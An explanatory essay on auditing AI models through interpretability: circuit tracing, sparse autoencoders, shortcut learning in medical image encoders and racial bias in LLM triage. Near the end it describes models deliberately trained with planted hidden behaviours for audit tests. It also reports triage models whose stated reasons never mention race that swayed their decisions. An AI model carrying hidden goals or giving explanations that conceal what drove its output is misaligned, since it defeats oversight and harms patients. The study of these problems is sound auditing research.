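A circuit is a set of components in a network that together produce one behaviour. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for one in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022 that is now far behind the frontier. They studied how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. A 7-billion-parameter version couldn't do this, so they needed a larger model.

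Their main test, activation patching, works much like the marker swap in the COVID-19 audit. The researchers run the model on one question but replace a component's activations with those from a question whose answer is a different letter. If the output moves towards that letter, the component matters. They recovered most of Chinchilla's performance by patching just 32 of its 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 blocks of neurons together.

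Establishing what these components represent was harder. Some heads seemed to find the correct letter by its place in the list, such as second or third. A simplified version of these heads worked as well as the original with the usual letters A, B, C and D, but recovered only a third to a half of the effect with random letters. Position was therefore only part of the explanation, and a user could easily write a question with unusual labels.

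Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced a model's neurons with features learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations as a few features from a large dictionary). These features correspond to recognizable concepts more often than neurons do. For a given prompt, an attribution graph then shows which features increased or reduced others as the model produced the next word.

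Rudin's objection to separate explanations applies here. In a small 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next word or word piece as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The method corrects for the mismatch by adding error terms that nobody can interpret. It also takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't explain why the model drew on one word of the prompt and not another. Even after the researchers remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

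*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to Austin, though there was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

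"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. It also says that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An auditor can't assume that the model's processing of the other prompts is harmless, because a failed graph isn't evidence of either harm or safety.

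Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether the replacement is necessary. They traced circuits directly through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. An attribution method that borrows a rule from relevance propagation found smaller circuits than integrated gradients, using one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. With the other neurons fixed at their average values, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for "are" over "is" after a plural subject.

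Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example. Their method selected 257 neurons, and from these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity changed the model's top answer, in ways that mostly fit the group's supposed role. The match with the Claude result is encouraging because both the model and the method were different. But a person chose the 23 neurons, knowing what steps to expect. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

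### Training a language model to be readable

OpenAI researchers tried to make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

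The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit has just nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

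A second circuit led to a prediction that would be useful in an audit. The model calculates how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers knew which input to try from reading the circuit, and most heatmaps don't provide that information.

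A researcher needed about a day to understand each of three circuits, which were chosen because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they conclude that nobody will be able to train a readable frontier model this way. They suggest instead training a sparse model to imitate a frontier model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those that involve deception. The audit would be easier because it would cover less, but someone would have to choose the right tasks.

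### Size, breadth and right answers

These cases help to separate three difficulties that usually occur together in a frontier model.

The first is the number of parts. The two hospital models have the same form and each predicts one thing, but one has 56 terms and the other 4,456, and only the first is practical to read in full. Automation may help, since language models can already describe neurons. But a model with few parameters can still be hard to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually. The same was not true of ordinary models such as Pythia-70m, which has only about a thousandth as many parameters as Chinchilla.

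Breadth of behaviour is a separate problem, because researchers find a circuit by running the model on inputs they have chosen. The same weight can play different roles in different circuits, so an account of what it does in one task may be wrong for another. The modular addition network avoided this problem because it had only one task. For Chinchilla, the explanation weakened when the same questions used new letters. A faster computer or a better tracing method would make each circuit easier to find, but it wouldn't give the auditor a list of all the behaviours to examine.

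The lack of an agreed right answer is a separate problem. Researchers knew that Austin is the capital of Texas and that text opened with a double quotation mark must close with one, so they could tell when a model was right and had some idea which steps to look for. An exact answer can also make an unfamiliar method, such as adding by rotation, acceptable if the sums are correct.

The pneumonia model shows that this difficulty can arise even in a model that anyone can read. It predicted deaths accurately, and asthmatics in the data did die less often. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. But the term that lowers predicted risk for asthmatics is dangerous for a doctor deciding whether to admit someone, because the doctor needs to know what would happen without that care.

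## Specialized tools built on general models

A developer who wants a tool for one medical task may have only a few hundred labelled images, which is too few to train a large network from scratch. A common solution is to take an encoder, a general model already trained on a large collection of images, and add a small classifier to it. Some of the finished tool's faults may come from the encoder, even though the tool looks narrow because it takes one kind of image and returns a few scores. An auditor who searched only the developer's images could miss those faults.

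### How a tool inherits a shortcut

An encoder turns an image x into a long list of numbers, Φ(x), called an embedding. Many encoders learn by self-supervision, which needs no labels because the images themselves supply the task, such as recognizing that two crops came from the same photograph. The developer can leave the encoder as it is and train only a set of weights, w, and an offset, θ:

score = w·Φ(x) + θ

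Suppose an embedding has two numbers. Lettering on an X-ray raises the first by 10, and cloudy lungs raise the second by 1. In the developer's films, lettering and disease always occur together. The classifier can raise the score of a diseased film by 1 with a weight of 0.1 on the first number or a weight of 1 on the second. Training methods often penalize the square of each weight, so the penalty is 0.01 for using the lettering and 1 for using the lungs. A classifier trained this way will therefore rely almost entirely on the lettering.

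The correlation is in the developer's films, but the encoder made the lettering the easier clue to use before the developer collected any films. Every other tool built on the same encoder starts with the same bias. If the encoder's embeddings contain no information about the lungs, no classifier that uses only those embeddings can recover it.

### Explaining why two images look alike

An ordinary heatmap explains the score for a class, such as pneumonia, but an encoder has no classes. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a 2024 preprint whose journal version appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, explains the similarity between two images instead. It measures similarity by the dot product of their embeddings, Φ(x)·Φ(x′). The method, BiLRP, applies relevance propagation to each number in both embeddings and multiplies the results:

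contribution of the pair (i, j) = Σₖ Rᵢ(Φₖ(x)) × Rⱼ(Φₖ(x′))

Here Rᵢ(Φₖ(x)) is the share of the embedding's k-th number that comes from part i of the first image, and Rⱼ(Φₖ(x′)) is the equivalent for part j of the second. Suppose two films have the embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 1), where the first number comes entirely from lettering and the second from the lungs. Their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. The two pieces of lettering contribute 6 and the two pairs of lungs contribute 1, so the films are scored as similar mainly because both have lettering on them.

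The researchers recreated the data shortage of early 2020 by combining 2,597 COVID-negative X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of them COVID-positive. They used PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, OpenAI's general encoder for images and text. Using BiLRP, they found that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of positive X-rays as similar because of the lettering on both.

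A classifier trained on these embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It got every NIH film right, but wrongly flagged 10 of the only 25 negative GitHub films in the test set (40%) as COVID-19. Heatmaps suggested that it made these mistakes because it treated the annotations in the upper right corner of the NIH films as evidence against COVID-19, and the negative GitHub films had different annotations.

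An auditor who knew the source of each film could have found this problem just by calculating accuracy separately for each source. BiLRP doesn't require knowing the sources or having a diagnostic task, so an auditor could use it before anyone builds a tool on the encoder. But the classifier's 2,992 training films make about 4.5 million pairs, and someone has to choose which pairs to examine.

*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, attributes PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to CLIP and calls such encoders a "single point of failure". CLIP did show the same reliance in the study's other experiments, but PubMedCLIP's further training on X-rays and captions may also have rewarded reading the lettering.

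### Trucks with logos and fish with people

The study then tested three general encoders on photographs of eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins were trained to match altered crops of the same image. For comparison, the study also tested a network of the same design trained on labeled images. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly by a classifier built on each network.

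| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish | Fish, people in picture | Fish, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo imitated the garbage truck watermark that had barely affected Anders and colleagues' network, but it did affect CLIP. Trucks mistaken for garbage trucks made up 55.1% of the CLIP classifier's errors on the altered images, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

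The evidence on fish is weaker. BiLRP showed that all three encoders matched pictures by the person holding the fish, and the study presents lower accuracy on pictures with people as the consequence. But only Barlow Twins was clearly less accurate on pictures with people. SimCLR did no better on pictures without people, and CLIP did slightly worse on them. The pattern of errors supports the study's explanation better. On pictures with people, more than 70% of the wrong answers from the classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins were one of the six fish most often photographed with people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

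The researchers attribute these habits more to the training method than to the data. Text in an image often helps match the image with its caption, and a person in the middle of a photograph makes it easy to match two crops of it. An auditor who knows how an encoder was trained therefore has some idea what to look for, even without access to the training data.

The study also corrected CLIP itself. Removing the five internal feature maps that responded most to text raised accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, without lowering it on the original pictures. Removing twenty reduced accuracy on both sets of pictures to 81.2%. Correcting the encoder helps tools built on it, though those that need to read text would presumably perform worse.

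### Better pictures and more missed defects

The industrial experiment used five products from MVTec, the factory benchmark used in the 2020 study by Kauffmann and colleagues. The main detector, D2Neighbors, scores a product by the squared distance between its image's pixels and those of the most similar normal images, without an encoder.

To explain its scores, the researchers split each image into frequencies, where low frequencies are broad shapes and high frequencies are fine detail. If the vectors vₖ represent the frequencies, the squared distance between a product x and a normal image u divides exactly:

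‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖ·(x − u))²

Each term is the contribution of one frequency. The defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies, but the detector also responded to high-frequency detail such as wood grain and individual toothbrush bristles.

To test a prediction that followed from this, the researchers shrank the photographs with better software that smooths out fine noise. D2Neighbors' average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. With less fine detail in the images, every product looked more normal. Resetting the alarm threshold might have recovered some of the loss.

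PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that does use a pretrained encoder, fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and on toothbrushes from 0.89 to 0.64. Blurring all images before training and testing raised PatchCore's score under the new conditions to 0.96 and D2Neighbors' to 0.93.

### The hospital's signature in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan the slices in slightly different ways, so each hospital's images have a recognizable look. Several groups have trained encoders on huge collections of these images, but the variety may not teach an encoder to disregard the hospital. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that self-supervised methods are designed to capture any differences in the data, including technical ones.

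An early test, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), examined ten encoders. When its classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse a cancer with other types of tissue from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the embeddings of nine of the ten encoders with 93–99% accuracy.

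Kömen and de Jong's team then built PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 types of tissue from 34 medical centres, and tested 20 encoders. Its robustness index looks at the images nearest to a given image in the embedding space and counts two kinds of neighbour:

- the same tissue type from a different hospital
- a different tissue type from the same hospital

The index is near 1 if the first kind dominates and near 0 if the second does. The encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877. BIFOLD reports that the hospital could be identified with 88–98% accuracy. It also describes a classifier that labeled a malignant patch normal with high confidence because it had learned to associate that patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

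*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports a weakness in the index. The index counts an image only if it has a close enough neighbour showing either the same tissue from another hospital or different tissue from the same hospital. On Camelyon, a set of lymph node images, fewer than half of the images counted, and the images that did differed from one encoder to the next. The paper's own measure searches as far as necessary for five neighbours of each kind and compares their average distances. It is positive for an image if the same-tissue neighbours are closer, and negative if the same-hospital neighbours are closer.

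Of the 20 encoders tested on Camelyon, 13 had a positive median, meaning that the tissue mattered more than the hospital for most images. But the hospital mattered more for some images in every encoder, from 9% of images for the best to 99% for the worst. Simple classifiers identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 91–100%, about as well as they distinguished tumour from normal tissue (93–99%).

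Grisi and colleagues also included an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, and its embeddings revealed the hospital with 91% accuracy. As with the photoacoustic machines, recovering the source is a poor test of whether an encoder is safe to use, because almost any good description of the image will include the stain, whether or not a diagnosis relies on it. The new measure is more informative because it compares the hospital's influence with the tissue's. Encoders that did better on it tended to lose less accuracy when the researchers gave the classifiers built on them a shortcut to exploit.

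Scale helps somewhat. PANDA-PLUS-Bench cites a correlation of 0.692 between the size of an encoder's training set and its robustness on PathoROB. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve tissue encoders were consistently more robust than older networks, but that medium-sized ones did as well as the largest. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found that some encoders performed well with new stains and scanners, particularly after the researchers added a few slides with varied stains to the training data. A hospital could do the same with its own slides, but only if it knows that staining is the problem.

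Correcting the embeddings afterwards also helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found that hospital signatures remained after software adjusted every slide to the same colours. In the later benchmark, such corrections reduced diagnostic errors but didn't eliminate them.

### Correcting the classifier with generated counterexamples

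In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) argue that neither scale nor self-supervision inherently removes shortcuts. Most of the support comes from the studies of CLIP and of tissue encoders, but they also tested UNI, a large tissue encoder. They correct shortcuts with counterfactual knowledge distillation, which later ranked first in Delzer and Bender's comparison.

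Suppose a classifier has learned that bluish slides contain cancer. The correction would work like this:

1. A generative model alters a slide of healthy tissue until the classifier calls it cancer. The easiest way is to make it bluer.
2. A teacher, who may be a pathologist, compares the two versions and judges whether the tissue itself has changed.
3. If only the colour has changed, the bluer slide joins the training data with the label "healthy".
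4. The classifier trains again, and the process repeats.

Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, but the teacher has to know what cancer looks like. In a simple test with coloured squares, a human teacher improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. The method also worked on two datasets when the shortcut matched the label in every training image. Reweighting the data can't help in that case because there are no exceptions to weight more heavily.

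The researchers tested UNI using 1,000 Camelyon17 images in which the hospital strongly predicted the label. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of hospital and label.

| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Classifier on UNI, encoder unchanged | 70.6% | 75.2% |
| Classifier on UNI, encoder also retrained | 67.9% | 70.6% |

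Before correction, the classifier performed much better with UNI, so a general encoder can reduce a tool's reliance on a shortcut without removing it. Retraining the encoder on the biased images made the result slightly worse. After correction, the small network trained from scratch performed best. These results come from only one dataset, and the teacher was again a model trained on data without the shortcut.

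When the encoder stays unchanged, this correction repairs only one tool, so another developer who builds on UNI would have to repeat the work. Removing CLIP's text features avoids the repetition but requires knowing which features to remove.

### One word in an emergency case

Language models can also do narrow jobs. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) used them for triage, which means deciding how urgently an emergency patient needs care. It adapted the swap test by changing only the patient's race. For example, "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" in one version and "a 47-year-old White male" in another.

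The 120 cases came from real emergency department records. Five copies of the same model assessed each patient independently, then discussed the case by exchanging decisions over two rounds. A final step used their answers to set the triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers tested five open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, none of them a frontier model. They also varied which copies could see each other's answers, using four arrangements, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

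In 57 of the 60 runs, the average decision was more urgent for the Black versions of the patients, and in the other three there was no difference. The average gap for each of the 20 combinations ranged from about 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 means that, across 120 patients, the decisions for the Black versions were more urgent by a net total of six levels, so most decisions did not change.

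The models' answers are partly random, so some decisions would differ even between identical descriptions, but random variation should favour each version about equally often. Before any discussion, the Llama model gave the more urgent level to the Black version 99 times and to the White version 11 times. For Phi-4, which had the least lopsided result, the counts were 63 and 26. The 60 runs are weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments would be, because they all used the same patients and only five models.

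Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. When Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two models that had to give reasons, the final triage level differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Accuracy scores would not have helped much either, since the models were about equally accurate for both versions.

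The researchers also tried to remove the gap. Hiding the patient's race from the final step changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level, because the earlier answers already reflected race. Telling every copy to set aside stereotypes made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing the mention of race from every copy's input eliminates the gap, since the two versions are then identical.

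The test was possible because the models' answers were limited and the researchers suspected that a specific variable, race, might affect them. Triage levels are numbers, so the researchers could subtract one from another and average the results. If the models had written free-form treatment plans, the wording would have differed every time, and someone would have had to decide which differences mattered. The researchers only needed to know that the triage level shouldn't depend on race when everything else in the description was the same, not which level was correct for each patient. The models didn't need to be narrow, because the form they filled in already limited their answers.

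The suspicion came from earlier studies that had found racial bias in individual models, and it could be tested with one word. A real record might omit the patient's race but contain details that correlate with it, such as a name or address. An auditor would have to think of those details before testing them.

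## Dictionaries of internal features, trained broadly or on one domain

The triage experiment began with a suspicion about race. An auditor with no particular suspicion would want a list of the concepts a model uses, to check for any that shouldn't be there. Researchers have tried to use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features as that list.

The dictionary's contents depend on the text researchers run through the model while training the autoencoder. Most researchers use a broad mixture. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue for using text from one domain instead and report that this works considerably better for medicine. If they are right, an auditor might gain some of the advantages of a narrow model by training the autoencoder on narrower data, without changing the model.

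### From activations to features and back

A language model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a sparse autoencoder has many more features than the layer has activations. Only a few features may be active at once. It processes a set of activations, x, in three steps:

1. The encoder gives every feature a score, z = Wx + b, where W and b are numbers learned in training.
2. A threshold removes the weak scores. Feature i keeps its score, so that fᵢ = zᵢ, if zᵢ is above its threshold θᵢ. Otherwise fᵢ = 0.
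3. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the active features' directions, dᵢ, in proportion to their scores: x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where c is a fixed offset.

Training adjusts all these numbers, including the thresholds, to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Suppose a layer has two activations with the values (3, 0.4). One feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). If only the first is active, with a score of 3, the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. Activating the second feature with a score of 0.4 removes the error but adds λ to the loss. This lowers the total loss if λ is 0.1 but raises it if λ is 0.2.

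The loss has no term for what a feature means. The shortest accurate description of the activations may not use the same concepts as the model, though researchers hope it will. If fever and cough nearly always occur together in the training text, using one feature for both adds λ to the loss, while using two adds 2λ. The autoencoder may then learn a single combined feature even if the model treats the symptoms separately. O'Neill and colleagues also cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn substantially different features if they start from different random values.

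Two common measures of a dictionary's quality are

variance explained = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

loss recovered = 1 − (L_dictionary − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

Each L is the language model's average error in predicting the next word or word piece. L_original is the error of the unaltered model, L_dictionary is the error when x̂ replaces x, and L_zero is the error when zeros replace x.

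If the activations have a variance of 10 and the reconstruction errors have a variance of 2.5, the dictionary explains 75% of the variance. If the three prediction errors are 2.0 for the original model, 2.4 with the dictionary and 10 with zeros, the loss recovered is 1 − 0.4/8 = 95%. This score makes the dictionary look better than it is, because replacing a whole layer with zeros severely damages the model used for comparison. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. With the reconstructed activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

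Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

### A medical dictionary for a general model

O'Neill and colleagues studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, a family of general language models from Google. They ran the models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from medical entrance exams, which came to roughly 50 million words and word pieces. They trained autoencoders on the activations of layer 20 and compared these autoencoders with GemmaScope, a public set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind had trained on broad text for the same models.

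The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the GemmaScope dictionaries at every sparsity level tested, and they also recovered more of the loss. Both kinds of dictionary were trained on the same general model, but the medical ones used data from a single domain.

To compare the features, the researchers had a language model describe each one from texts that activated it, then tested whether the description could predict which other texts would activate it. The table gives some of their published examples, with F1 scores for the predictions.

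| Medical dictionary | F1 | Broad dictionary | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | The word "get" and its variants | 0.99 |
| The femur in bone injuries | 1.00 | The word "used" and its variants | 0.99 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Chambers of the heart | 0.93 | The words "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the ear | 0.91 | Medical images | 0.91 |

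A doctor would find the left side more useful. But the scores are about equally high on both sides, because it is easy to predict when a feature for "get" will be active. A high score therefore shows that a description fits, even if the feature isn't worth knowing about. The medical dictionary also had word-level features, including one for "lapse" that responded to a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. In this comparison, it had about 65,000 features, while the broad dictionary had about 32,000.

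O'Neill and colleagues then examined the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that each kind of dictionary doesn't reproduce. If a linear formula can predict this error from the original activations, the dictionary probably missed features it could have represented, since its features are linear directions too. A linear formula predicted the broad dictionaries' errors better than the medical dictionaries' errors. The medical dictionaries' errors were also smaller, and a larger share of them was nonlinear, so adding more features of the same kind would capture less of them.

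Even a very large broad dictionary can have gaps. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model could list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

They conclude that a medical dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features the domain requires. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a dictionary could explain nearly all the variance and still lack a feature for a rare drug interaction. They also describe no separate test set, so some of the advantage may come from fitting the exam questions, especially in the largest dictionary, which had over a million features. They mention experiments using the features to control the model's behaviour, but give no results.

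### An auditor who can't name the domain

The medical dictionaries did better in the comparison, but O'Neill and colleagues tested them only on medical text. A dictionary trained on exam questions probably wouldn't describe computer code well. This hardly matters to a hospital that uses a general model only to answer medical questions. It is a serious problem for an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour in a frontier model, because the auditor would have to guess the domain before training the dictionary.

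Other researchers found that dictionaries trained on the broad text used for a model's initial training had no features for refusing a request, while dictionaries trained on chats did. O'Neill and colleagues cite this as a reason to choose data that fits the task. But someone who didn't know that refusals happen in chats could have chosen the wrong data and missed those features.

An auditor could respond by training many dictionaries, each for a domain such as law, chemistry or programming. Training each one would take fairly little compute if 50 million words and word pieces are enough. But a hundred dictionaries of 65,000 features each would contain 6.5 million features, and the auditor couldn't easily tell which features in one dictionary correspond to those in another. The auditor would also still have to think of which domains to include. For example, a model that gives worse medical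 advice when the user mentions a lawsuit might do nothing unusual on ordinary medical or legal text.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose choosing a set of comparison models instead of a domain. They train one dictionary jointly on several models, called the reference panel, and describe its features once. To audit a new model, they run it and the panel on the same text and fit a decoder, D, that rebuilds the new model's activations, h, from the panel's feature scores, z. They then train a second dictionary on whatever is left:

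remainder = h − Dz

The remainder should contain what is specific to the new model. Wu and Che tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, auditing Mistral and Qwen each against the other four. They had trained versions of both to promote a fictional dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the remainder's features by how much more active each was in answers showing the planted behaviour than in ordinary answers. A feature for that behaviour came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best related feature ranked 12th with an ordinary dictionary and 9th with a dictionary shared between two models. Suppressing the top six features in the remainder stopped the behaviour, although it sometimes made answers generic.

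However, Wu and Che trained these remainder dictionaries on transcripts in which the model was already promoting the dessert, so anyone who read them would have noticed the behaviour. The experiment shows the method can find where a model represents a known behaviour, which is easier than finding a behaviour nobody has seen.

Wu and Che also found a group of features in Qwen's remainder that they hadn't planted. These features concerned emergency powers, suspending news media during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. Suppressing them reduced the share of law-and-order answers on a selected set of social questions from 100% to 42%, and left answers about mathematics, recipes and the weather unchanged. But Wu and Che found the group by comparing political text with other text, so they had already chosen a topic. The panel's features also left 59% of the variance unexplained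 in Mistral and 73% in Qwen, so much of the remainder may be ordinary.

Wu and Che acknowledge that a fault shared by every model in the panel will look normal. In a panel of the COVID-19 classifiers, reading the laterality markers would have looked normal, because so many of those models were trained on the same kind of data. Frontier models probably share much of their training data too.

### Whether a feature keeps its meaning

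Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the name depends on which collection of texts they search. In 2021 researchers described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. A neuron or a combination of neurons could appear to encode one simple concept while actually encoding something far more complex. Dictionary features describe combinations of this kind. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the text collections, each of which covers a narrow slice of the sentences people can write. They advised testing every interpretation on several datasets.

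The illusion is less of a problem in a narrow model. If a feature seems to mean "enlarged heart" across a large and varied set of chest X-rays, its response to a photograph of a truck matters little, because nobody will submit one. But a general model will receive inputs very different from those used to interpret its features. The "taste sensations" feature might also respond to restaurant reviews or to remarks about someone's taste in music, and testing it only on medical exam questions would never reveal this.

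*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) measures how well descriptions of features carry over from one medical collection to others. Bouchacourt and Brison, who work at the French healthcare technology company Doctolib, studied search systems that turn medical questions and passages into embeddings to find passages that answer the questions. Their main autoencoder represented each embedding with at most 64 of its 3,072 features. They trained it on CURE, a collection of about 245,000 texts, mostly passages from biomedical articles, and had a language model describe the features using only those texts.

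A language model then read each description and predicted whether the feature would be active on a new text. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.44 on CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five collections that the autoencoder had never seen. The meanings partly carried over, but this was an easy test of transfer because all five collections were biomedical. The drop was about as large on research abstracts similar to CURE's texts as on questions from an online forum, so it's hard to predict from a text's style how well the descriptions will work.

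The weak correlations may be partly due to the small size of the model that made the predictions. Five clinicians who did the same task got 27 of 30 cases right when the researchers combined their answers. However, the features the clinicians judged came from the 60 that had scored best in the automatic test.

The features could still explain individual mistakes. For a question about which laboratory tests newborns on oral retinoids need, the system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. The acne passage scored highly on features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance, all of which it mentioned repeatedly. Of the four features that differed most between the passages, only the one for infant health raised the score of the right passage, and the other three outweighed it.

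A feature can also fail to respond to texts that fit its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 examples that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In a GemmaScope dictionary with a million features, 82 of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer.

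Most features therefore did well, and the new texts were fair tests. In a sample of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, human judges called 79% indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. But the study left out rare features, some of which an auditor would probably care about most, and features that needed more context. These exclusions removed about four fifths of the features sampled from this dictionary.

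Low sensitivity is a particular problem for an audit that finds nothing. If a "harmful request" feature does not activate, the request may be harmless, or the feature may have failed to detect the harm. One known cause of such misses is that a specific feature can replace a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because algebra has its own feature. Larger dictionaries make these misses more common. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. An auditor who enlarges the dictionary to cover more concepts therefore gets features that are, on average, less reliable.

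Averages can also make a dictionary look better than it is, because they count every feature equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of dictionaries and found that the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some dictionaries. The features that contributed most tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest, so an auditor who samples features at random will mostly see the more interpretable, less redundant ones.

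### Dictionaries in medical imaging

MedCLIP is a model trained to match chest X-rays with their written reports. In *MEDSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on MedCLIP's image embeddings, so both the model and the data were narrow. The autoencoder's dictionary explained 98% of the variance, but 30% of its features were never active.

They first measured how strongly each feature correlated with 14 X-ray labels, such as pneumonia and enlarged heart, and how evenly those correlations were spread across the labels. The average entropy was 2.25 for the dictionary's features and 2.38 for the numbers in the original embedding. This is a small improvement, equivalent to spreading evenly over about 4.8 labels instead of 5.2.

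They then had MedGemma, a Google model for medical text and images, name each feature and pick out the images that should activate it. MedGemma was right at least 70% of the time for 21 differently named features, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the original embedding's numbers did as well, but the dictionary had 16 times as many candidates. The best feature, for severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air, reached 82%.

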